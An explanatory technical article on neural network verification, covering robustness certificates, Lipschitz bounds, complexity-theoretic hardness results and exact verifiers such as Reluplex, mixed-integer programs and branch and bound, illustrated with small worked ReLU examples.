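# Why semidefinite and combinatorial verification of neural networks does not scale, and what replaces it

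## What a neural network verifier has to prove

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property the outputs should have, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. Much of the field's work responds to the discovery that a small, deliberate change to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Its methods now also apply to networks for power grids, malware detection and aircraft. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run the leading verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest round, in which thirteen tools took part. One of the competition's standing benchmarks is ACAS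 Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to prevent collisions.

### The network

Most verification theory starts from the feed-forward network. Its input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The first layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W_1, adds a fixed vector b_1, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of the result. Further layers repeat the operation with their own weights, and the last matrix, W_m, produces the output with no activation after it:

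f(x) = W_m σ( … σ(W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) … ) + b_m

The activation function here is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry it is applied to is a hidden neuron. The network has m weight matrices, n hidden neurons in total, w neurons in its widest hidden layer, and d input coordinates. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons in six hidden layers and five inputs, so m = 7, n = 300 and d = 5. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

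A network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate nearly everything in this section. It has two inputs and two classes, A and B:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

score of A = h_1 + h_2, score of B = 1

Here m, n, w and d all equal 2. The rows of W_1 are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of W_2 are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The constant score of B comes from b_2. At the input (0, 0), class A scores 0 and class B scores 1, so the network predicts B.

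### A local question and a global one

The local question concerns one input x with true class y: does any input within distance ε of x receive a different class? Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, put it in terms of a margin, the score of y minus the score of a rival class j. For each rival the verifier has to solve

minimize f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ within ε of x.

If all of these minima are positive, the prediction cannot change. A positive lower bound on each minimum is enough to prove this, so most methods compute lower bounds rather than exact minima.

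Most benchmarks measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so the region within distance ε is a box. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 1/255 lets each colour channel change by one brightness level. Work on Lipschitz constants generally uses Euclidean distance, which makes the region a ball, and the examples below do the same.

The global question does not mention any particular input. It asks for the Lipschitz constant of the network, the smallest L such that

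‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. A ReLU layer has constant 1, and a matrix W has constant ‖W‖, its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the weight matrices gives the product bound, which is usually far too large. In the two-neuron network, both matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The bound is exact here because the score of A is 2x_1, which changes twice as fast as x_1, wherever both neurons are active.

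### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

An answer to the global question gives a partial answer to every local one. Let L be any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by at most ε, the vector of scores moves by at most L·ε. The gap between the top class and a rival closes fastest when all of that movement goes into lowering the one score and raising the other by equal amounts. A movement of length L·ε split in this way changes each score by L·ε/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·ε. No rival can overtake the top class within radius ε if

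top score − best rival score ≥ √2 · L · ε.

A strict inequality also rules out ties. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this condition and uses it to train networks with larger certified regions. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves it geometrically, by showing that the distance from the score vector to the nearest point where two classes tie is the gap divided by √2. The constant depends on how distance is measured. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a general version for the p-norm, with constant 2 to the power 1 − 1/p. This equals √2 for Euclidean distance and 2 when distance is the largest change in any coordinate.

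At the input (0, 0) of the two-neuron network, the gap is 1 and L is 2, so the certified radius is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354. The true radius is 0.5, the distance to (0.5, 0), where class A first reaches a score of 1. The certified radius is smaller because it allows for a fall in class B's score, which is constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a second version that avoids this loss. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last matrix, here √2, by the distance between the two classes' rows in that matrix, also √2. The gap can then change at a rate of at most 2, so the certified radius is 1/2, which equals the true radius.

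The guarantee can be much looser for real networks. For a convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step of the argument gives away. The gap between their computed bound and the actual global Lipschitz constant accounted for a factor of 39.9, the gap between the global constant and the local one near each input for 1.13, and the gap between the guarantee from the local constant and the smallest perturbation that an attack could find for 1.82. These figures are rough because searching for steep gradients gives only lower estimates of the true constants. Still, most of the looseness in that network came from the bound on L rather than the margin argument.

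Converting a Euclidean certificate from a ball to a box weakens it further. A certificate of radius r covers simultaneous changes of only r/√d in each of the d coordinates. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, d = 3,072, so the radius is divided by about 55.

### The vocabulary, on two neurons

An activation pattern specifies which ReLUs are on for a given input. In the example, the lines x_2 = x_1 and x_2 = −x_1 cut the plane into four wedges, one for each pattern. The score of A is 2x_1 where both neurons are on, x_1 + x_2 or x_1 − x_2 where only one is, and 0 where neither is. Inside each wedge the network is linear and easy to analyse.

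A neuron is unstable if its input can be both positive and negative over the region under examination. Both neurons stay on around the point (1, 0) for any radius below 0.707, so a verifier has a single linear function to check. Both are unstable around (0, 0) at every radius, and all four on/off patterns occur. The number of unstable neurons often predicts difficulty better than the size of the network does. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, and the new versions are harder to verify.

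To show that the prediction stays B within a radius of 0.4 around (0, 0), the verifier has to prove that h_1 + h_2 stays below 1 there. Checking each of the four patterns shows that the maximum of h_1 + h_2 is 0.8, at (0.4, 0), so the property holds with 0.2 to spare. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the exact problem is NP-hard.

A relaxation avoids the enumeration by solving an easier problem whose allowed set contains the true set. The crudest relaxation treats the neurons separately. Each input to a ReLU ranges from −0.566 to 0.566, so each output is at most 0.566 and their sum is at most 1.13. This exceeds 1, so the check is inconclusive. The bound is safe but loose, because it adds the worst cases for h_1 and h_2 even though no single input produces both. A better relaxation bounds each ReLU from above by the straight line joining its end points. Adding the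 two lines gives x_1 + 0.566, which is at most 0.966. This is just below 1, so it completes the proof.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it is given. The crude check above is sound but not complete. It returns "unknown" both at radius 0.4, where the property is true, and at radius 0.6, where the property is false because A scores 1.2 at (0.6, 0). Enumerating the four patterns is both sound and complete.

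Soundness in this sense assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations on the machine running them and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore may not hold for the deployed network.

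A semidefinite program optimizes a linear objective over a matrix that must satisfy linear constraints and have no negative eigenvalues. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) details the formulation verifiers use to turn a ReLU network into such a program. The equation h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2) is equivalent to three conditions: h_1 ≥ 0, h_1 ≥ x_1 + x_2, and h_1(h_1 − x_1 − x_2) = 0. The third contains products of variables, so verifiers introduce a 5 × 5 matrix P whose rows and columns correspond to 1, x_1, x_2, h_1 and h_2, and whose entries stand for the products of these quantities. The condition is linear in the entries of P. If those entries are the actual products, P has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation drops the rank requirement but keeps the eigenvalue requirement.

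The semidefinite program gives the exact maximum on the example. Adding the two product conditions gives h_1² + h_2² = x_1(h_1 + h_2) + x_2(h_1 − h_2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ε·√2·√(h_1² + h_2²), so h_1² + h_2² is at most 2ε², and h_1 + h_2 is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.4 this bound is 0.8, the true maximum. These steps also hold for the entries of any P without negative eigenvalues, so the semidefinite program reaches the same bound without examining any activation patterns. The drawback is the size of the matrix, whose side length grows with the total number of inputs and neurons.

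### What "large" means

Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because difficulty also depends on the property and the architecture. In the 2026 competition, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The two sets of properties were not equally hard, since some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, while the transformer benchmark excluded every case that a simple method could prove.

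A network can be large in depth, width, input dimension or number of classes, and the region around the input can be large too. Methods differ in which of these they can handle. Fazlyab and colleagues describe the Lipschitz method of Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet as scaling well with width but exponentially with the number of layers. According to Boyer and colleagues, semidefinite relaxations of the local problem become looser as depth grows, and the standard version needs a separate program for every rival class, or 999 programs per image for a dataset with a thousand classes. They propose a formulation that handles all the rivals in one program. Verifiers that cut the input region into smaller boxes are limited mainly by the input dimension d, because halving every coordinate once produces 2 to the power d boxes. With two inputs that is only four boxes, and several tools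 in the competition solved every instance of a benchmark whose networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

Ladner and colleagues list results that allow a fairly direct comparison of narrower and wider convolutional networks, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33%. Verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, fell from 66.04% to 60.28%, even though ordinary accuracy rose. Timeouts increased by more than verified accuracy fell, so the wider network may be no less robust but harder to verify. At ε = 8/255, with networks trained for that radius, timeouts stayed near 1.3% when the network was widened.

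The radius matters mostly because it affects how many neurons are unstable. For a fixed network, enlarging the region can add unstable neurons, as happens around (1, 0) in the example once ε exceeds 0.707, but it never removes any.

### Why attacks prove nothing

An alternative is to look for a counterexample. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the region, takes repeated small steps in the direction that most reduces the margin, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the region. If the attack finds an input with the wrong class, that input disproves the property. Most verifiers run such an attack first because it takes little compute. If it finds nothing, the property is still unproven, because the region contains infinitely many points that the attack never checked.

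The two-neuron network shows how an attack can miss a counterexample. The property is false at radius 0.6 around (0, 0), but an attack that starts at (−0.3, 0) cannot move, because both neurons are off there and the score of A is flat at zero, which leaves no gradient to follow. Restarting from many random points would solve the problem here, but not in general. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify particular chosen points by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else, then discarded every case where a stronger attack found a counterexample. This left 206 known counterexamples that the attacks could not find. Several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, had bugs that made them "prove" properties these points violate. On the 60 problems of this kind in the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool that relies on projected gradient descent for its counterexamples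 found none, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

Sampling the outputs more cleverly still does not prove that a property holds. The competition tool SobolBox spreads test points evenly through the input region, refines the most extreme ones by optimization, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. These verdicts are high-confidence but unsound, according to the tool's own description.

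The same limitation makes verifiers hard to check. On the vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 123 instances, while ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proving 200 out of 200. ACT's result may be correct, but a false proof on this benchmark would probably go unnoticed because the designers had screened out the instances where an attack succeeds. Zhou and colleagues recall that another verifier, Marabou, also reported 100% on the vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and that its result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

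## Why exact answers are hard in the worst case

The argument that no method can be fast and exact on every network comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The existence of 2ⁿ possible activation patterns is not enough to show this, because a method might avoid enumerating them, as the semidefinite program did on the two-neuron network.

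### What NP-hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length N, such as N² or N³. Complexity theorists call such algorithms efficient. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logic formula makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Checking one assignment is easy, but the number of assignments doubles with every added variable.

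A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for one NP-hard problem would solve everything in NP efficiently, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible (the assumption P ≠ NP). We can prove a new problem NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it in polynomial time. For verification, the NP question is whether the region contains a counterexample. A complete verifier always answers this question yes or no, so the hardness applies to it.

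### Writing a logic formula in ReLUs

The original translation of 3SAT into ReLU verification is due to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which introduced an exact verifier of that name. The translation had a flaw, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified and repaired. One of their examples is the formula

(X_1 or X_2 or X_3) and (not X_1 or X_2 or not X_3) and (not X_2 or X_3 or X_4).

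The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and represents "not x" as 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have values p, q and r becomes one ReLU, max(0, 1 − p − q − r), which is 0 when at least one term is true and 1 when all three are false.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 1/2, every term is 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and any formula at all appears to be satisfied. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork that was meant to admit only inputs near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it admits everything in between as well. Their replacement uses two ReLUs per variable to compute |x − 1/2|. Between 0 and 1, this reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at the two end points. The whole formula becomes

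f(x) = |x_1 − ½| + |x_2 − ½| + |x_3 − ½| + |x_4 − ½| − max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2 − x_3) − max(0, x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − 1) − max(0, x_2 − x_3 − x_4).

The first four terms add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. At such inputs, each violated clause subtracts 1. So f reaches 2 somewhere in the box if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Here (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 2, while (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives 1. A verifier that can always decide whether f stays below 2 can therefore solve 3SAT.

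This network has two weight matrices, four inputs and 11 hidden neurons. A formula with d variables and c clauses needs 2d + c hidden neurons, so the network's size grows linearly while the number of possible assignments grows exponentially with d. Verification is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also proved that, with more layers, the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, so the hardness does not depend on unusual weights.

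The difficulty comes from choosing the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the search for a counterexample is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had argued that the problem belongs to NP by using a counterexample as the short proof, but they had not shown that its coordinates could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired this second gap by using the activation pattern as the proof instead, since it needs only one bit per neuron. The same reasoning shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

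### The same obstacle for Lipschitz constants

For a network with a single output, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest gradient on any of its linear pieces. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, even with two weight matrices. Their proof uses a network that adds up its hidden neurons, so its gradient at any point is the sum of the rows of W_1 that belong to active neurons. They choose W_1 so that every activation pattern occurs, which makes the Lipschitz constant the length of the longest vector that a subset of the rows can sum to.

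The score of A in the two-neuron network has this form. The rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their sum (2, 0) has length 2, the correct constant. Taking every row is not always best, because if the second row were (−1, 0), the sum would be (0, 1), with length 1, while the first row alone has length √2. With n rows there are 2ⁿ subsets to compare, and finding the best one amounts to maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is an NP-hard problem. Scaman and Virmaux therefore used estimates, including one called SeqLip.

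Approximating the answer with a guaranteed error is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed this in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* for networks with one output, measuring distance either by the sum of the coordinate changes (the 1-norm) or by the largest of them (the ∞-norm). Let N be the length of the network's description. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant within a factor of N^c of the true value, for any constant c below 1. Their proof translates the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge into the problem of estimating this constant.

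*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple argument that extends this to every factor and every p-norm. The argument starts from a network g for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. Passing the output through one more ReLU gives max(0, g). If g is never positive, this function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is greater than 0. An algorithm that approximated the constant within any multiplicative factor could distinguish these two cases, and so decide whether g is ever positive.

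| Source | Problem | Distance | Depth at which hardness begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and Lange | Exact verification over a box | None needed | m = 2 |
| Scaman and Virmaux | Exact Lipschitz constant | Euclidean | m = 2 |
| Froese and colleagues | Exact Lipschitz constant | Every p-norm | m = 2 |
| Jordan and Dimakis | Lipschitz constant within a nearly linear factor | 1-norm and ∞-norm | m = 3 |
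| Froese and colleagues | Lipschitz constant within any factor | Every p-norm | m = 3 |

### Counting the linear pieces

The 3SAT translation uses one input per logical variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, are easier to verify. When the number of inputs d is small, most activation patterns never occur, so a verifier can list the network's linear pieces instead.

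Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the lines that cut the plane into four wedges in the two-neuron example. In d dimensions, w hyperplanes create at most about w^d regions. Within each region, the second-layer neurons are again linear functions of the input, so they cut it into at most about w^d smaller regions. After m − 1 hidden layers, there are at most about w^((m−1)d) regions.

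The enumeration algorithm that Froese and colleagues analyse works through the network layer by layer. It stores each region with the linear formula that holds there, and discards combinations of on and off neurons that occur nowhere in the input space. Solving a linear program in each final region then answers the verification question, and the largest gradient norm over all regions is the Lipschitz constant.

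For w = 100, m = 3 and d = 5, the formula gives 100^(2 × 5) = 10^20, ignoring constant factors. One hundred hyperplanes can cut five-dimensional space into at most 79,375,496 regions, rather than 10^10, so this network has at most about 6.3 × 10^15 regions. That is far fewer than the 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, activation patterns of its 200 hidden neurons, but still too many to enumerate in the worst case. At a thousand regions per second, it would take about 200,000 years.

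### Why a much better enumeration is unlikely

When m and d are fixed, w^((m−1)d) is a polynomial in w, but its exponent increases with d. A stronger property is fixed-parameter tractability in d, which means that some algorithm solves the problem in time f(d) · N^k, where f can be any function but k does not depend on d. At d = 10 and N = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^d · N² steps needs about 10^9, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30. Some questions about networks are fixed-parameter tractable. For example, when m = 2, checking that a network never sends two different inputs to the same output takes (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial.

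Verification is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable in d, meaning that no algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^k. Complexity theorists sort problems that seem not to be fixed-parameter tractable into classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in W[1], so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would make every problem in W[1] fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether an m-layer network's output is ever positive is W[m−1]-hard in d for every m ≥ 2, so each additional layer raises the hardness result by one class.

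The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that solving 3SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v, so no algorithm can solve it in time 2^(v/log v) or any other time whose exponent grows more slowly than v. The hypothesis also has a consequence for finding cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. If the hypothesis is true, finding a clique of k vertices in a graph of size N takes time N raised to a power that grows in proportion to k.

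Froese and colleagues extend this limit to neural networks by encoding the search for a k-vertex clique as a neural network with only k inputs and two weight matrices. They use a version of the problem in which the vertices are divided into k groups and the clique must contain one vertex from each. They assign each vertex a whole number, and the i-th input selects a vertex from group i when its value is close to that vertex's number. For each vertex, three ReLUs produce a spike of height 1 at its number. For each edge, three more produce a spike wherever two inputs add up to the sum of its endpoints' numbers.

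The vertices must be numbered so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. If one group holds 1 and 2 and another holds 4 and 8, a sum of 6 can only come from vertices 2 and 4. The network's output is the total of all the spikes. For k = 3, it can reach 6 if the clique exists, one for each of the three vertices and three edges, and at most 5 if it does not.

Because d equals k, a verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than d would find cliques fast enough to contradict the hypothesis. For any fixed depth, the enumeration is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. An algorithm might still halve the exponent, which would be a large gain in practice.

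Depth has a similar effect. In another of their constructions, the first layers extract the digits of a single input number one at a time, so one input can encode many separate choices. Verification is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one input if depth is unlimited, and for any fixed d the exponent must grow in proportion to m.

### Random noise does not remove the hardness

The weights in these constructions satisfy exact relationships that training is unlikely to produce. If the hard cases depended on those relationships, a little random noise in the weights would make verification easy. Smoothed analysis can test this idea. An adversary picks the worst instance, random noise slightly shifts every number in it, and the analysis averages the running time over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for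 linear programs, performs well in practice.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight and bias, and the results are rounded to a fixed precision and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The input region and the threshold are unchanged. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, its numerical precision and 1/σ for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The result already holds at σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, starting weights between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs to each hidden neuron.

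The proof starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. It needs this gap because the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. In an ordinary translation of 3SAT, a single violated clause can be all that separates the two possible answers, and the noise would eventually exceed that difference. Soltanalian encodes a formula with c clauses using four ReLUs per clause, plus one inactive neuron that only sets the precision. The network's maximum output is exactly (c − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

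This maximum is c/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3c for one of the others. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of c/60, or about 0.017c, on each side. At σ = 2^−11, the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009c on average. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to c, so the margin stays larger at any size. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−c/8). A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula quickly and with high probability.

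Soltanalian illustrated the role of the margin with numerical tests on networks made of up to 128 copies of a small block. When every copy contained a violated clause, the noise level at which his bound guaranteed the right answer half the time stayed near 0.0011. When only one copy contained a violated clause, that noise level fell from 0.0012 for a single block to 0.0000085 for 128.

However, the adversary still chooses the starting network, and the noise is small compared with the weights. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier will take on trained networks. The theorem does rule out one explanation for why trained networks might be easier to verify, namely that their weights are not specially aligned.

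### What the results leave open

NP-hardness describes how computation time grows over an infinite family of networks, including the worst ones anyone could construct, so it does not determine how hard a particular trained network is to verify. For the ACAS Xu networks, with w = 50, m = 7 and d = 5, the region formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of these networks in 2017, including that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more. Jordan and Dimakis likewise built an exact method for computing Lipschitz constants, even though they had proved that it must sometimes take exponential time. They reasoned that solvers usually finish well before the worst case, but they did not expect the method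 to scale to the largest image classifiers.

The number of unstable neurons, u, helps explain such results. A verifier needs to solve at most 2^u linear programs, or about a million for u = 20, however many stable neurons the network has. Branch and bound reduces this number by discarding whole groups of activation patterns. Neither argument shows that trained networks are easy to verify in general, since u can be in the thousands. Whether they are is an empirical question that hardness proofs cannot settle.

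Hardness also does not rule out fast methods that are sound but incomplete, such as the product bound. For networks with three or more weight matrices, the approximation results rule out a fast upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that is guaranteed to stay within some fixed factor of the true value. Every fast bound is therefore extremely loose on some networks, but it can still be tight enough on networks that people train or design with the bound in mind.

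Restricting the architecture can remove some of the hardness. In an input-convex network, every weight matrix after the first has only nonnegative entries, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of such a network takes polynomial time to compute for the 1-norm, at any depth. The network's gradients all lie in a polytope, a region with flat faces, that has a compact description. For a network with d inputs, the 1-norm constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient coordinate, and finding it takes 2d linear programs, one for each coordinate and sign. The ∞-norm constant is the largest sum of absolute values, which takes one linear program for each of the 2^d combinations of signs. The ∞-norm problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d, but practical only when d is small. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072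 inputs, the 1-norm takes 6,144 linear programs and the ∞-norm takes 2^3072.

Computing the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for input-convex networks, because the network in Scaman and Virmaux's proof adds its hidden neurons with weights of 1 and is therefore input-convex. For local verification, the difficulty depends on the direction of the property. A linear program can prove that a convex output stays above a threshold by finding the output's minimum. Proving that the output stays below a threshold requires finding its maximum, and Soltanalian gives a simple example in which this is hard. The network in the example takes one input between 0 and 1 for each vertex of a graph and adds up |x_i − x_j| over all the edges. It is input-convex, but its maximum is the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups, and finding that number is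 another classic NP-hard problem.

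## Exact verifiers that search over neuron states

Satisfiability solvers, mixed-integer programs, and branch and bound are three families of complete verifiers. Because the problem is NP-hard, they can take exponential time in the worst case, but they finish quickly on many networks that people want to check. All three search over the on/off states of the unstable neurons. They differ in how they represent a neuron whose state is still open and in how they rule out groups of states at once.

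One small example can illustrate all three. Add a third hidden neuron to the two-neuron network:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2), h_3 = max(0, x_2)

score of A = h_1 + h_2 + h_3, score of B = 1

Let the region be the box where x_1 and x_2 both lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The inputs to h_1 and h_2 range from −0.6 to 0.6, and the input to h_3 from −0.3 to 0.3. All three neurons are unstable, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations of states. The verifier has to prove that B wins everywhere in the box. B does, because A's highest score there is 0.9, at the corner (0.3, 0.3).

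### Satisfiability solvers and Reluplex

A satisfiability solver searches for values that meet a list of conditions or proves that none exist. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver also accepts conditions on numbers, such as linear inequalities. To verify a property, one gives the solver the conditions for a counterexample: x lies in the box, the network equations hold, and the score of A is at least 1. If no values meet them, the property holds.

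Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, which handles linear conditions but not ReLUs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. The solver first uses simplex to satisfy the linear conditions alone. It then looks for a ReLU whose output is wrong for its input, changes one of the two values, and runs simplex again to restore any linear condition that the change broke.

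In the example, simplex might start at x = (0, 0) with outputs 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to the required 1. But h_1 has input 0, so its output should be 0 rather than 0.6. One repair raises the input to 0.6, which moves x to (0.3, 0.3). The correct outputs there are 0.6, 0 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.9, so bringing the total back to 1 makes another output wrong. No series of repairs can succeed, because there is no counterexample. The solver eventually has to split a ReLU into two cases, neuron on and neuron off, and each case replaces that ReLU with linear conditions.

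Splitting guarantees that the search terminates, but many ReLUs never need to be split, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to convolutional networks. The lazy treatment saves work because the solver splits a ReLU only when repairs fail.

SMT solvers can also learn from failed cases. Suppose the solver assumes that h_3 is on and h_1 is off, and finds a contradiction. It analyzes the conflict and finds that h_1 being off was enough to cause it, since h_2 and h_3 alone cannot reach 1. The solver records that h_1 must be on, so it doesn't try turning h_1 off again when it later turns h_3 off. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the 2026 competition, combines this kind of learning with bounds on the network's outputs.

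### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Take an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, and suppose z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. One binary variable a, equal to 0 or 1, records its state, and four inequalities describe it exactly:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because h = z when l ≥ 0 and h = 0 when u ≤ 0. The program therefore has one binary variable per unstable neuron.

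Solvers begin by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities leaves

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The relaxation bounds the ReLU's output from above by the straight line joining its values at l and u, the lower and upper bounds on its input z. The same relaxation completed the proof on the two-neuron network. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the line allows outputs up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.3 when the range is −0.6 to 0.6. Halving the range halves this error, so computing tight values of l and u before the search starts reduces the error throughout the search.

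### Branch and bound by hand

Branch and bound computes an upper bound on the score of A in the current case. If the bound is below 1, the case contains no counterexample, and the verifier discards it along with every activation pattern it covers. Otherwise, the verifier picks a neuron, splits the case in two, and repeats the process on each new case.

With all three neurons relaxed, the upper lines add up to x_1 + x_2/2 + 0.75. The maximum over the box is 1.2, so the verifier has to split. Choosing h_1 first gives this search:

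| Case | Bound on the score of A | What follows | Patterns covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | 1.2 | Split on h_1 | 8 |
| h_1 off | 0.6 | Discard | 4 |
| h_1 on | 1.2 | Split on h_2 | 4 |
| h_1 on, h_2 on | 0.9 | Discard | 2 |
| h_1 on, h_2 off | 0.9 | Discard | 2 |

In the second row, for instance, h_1 is 0 and the lines for h_2 and h_3 add up to x_1/2 + 0.45, which is at most 0.6. That calculation eliminates four patterns at once. The search never splits h_3 and ends with three leaves instead of eight.

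The order of splitting affects the number of subproblems. Splitting on h_3, then h_1, then h_2 takes seven subproblems rather than five, so verifiers put effort into predicting which split will tighten the bound most. If the property is false, the search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, such as the point (0.4, 0.4), which gives A a score of 1.2 when the box is widened to 0.4.

General mixed-integer solvers run the same kind of search on the binary variables and solve a linear program at every node. The leading neural network verifiers replace most of those linear programs with bound propagation, a layer-by-layer calculation that needs less computation but gives somewhat looser bounds, and they process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). When a network has only a few inputs, they often split the input box instead of the neurons.

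### Why the number of unstable neurons grows

The search tree for k unstable neurons grows to its full 2^k leaves if no bound is tight enough to discard a case before every neuron is fixed. Each additional unstable neuron can then double the work.

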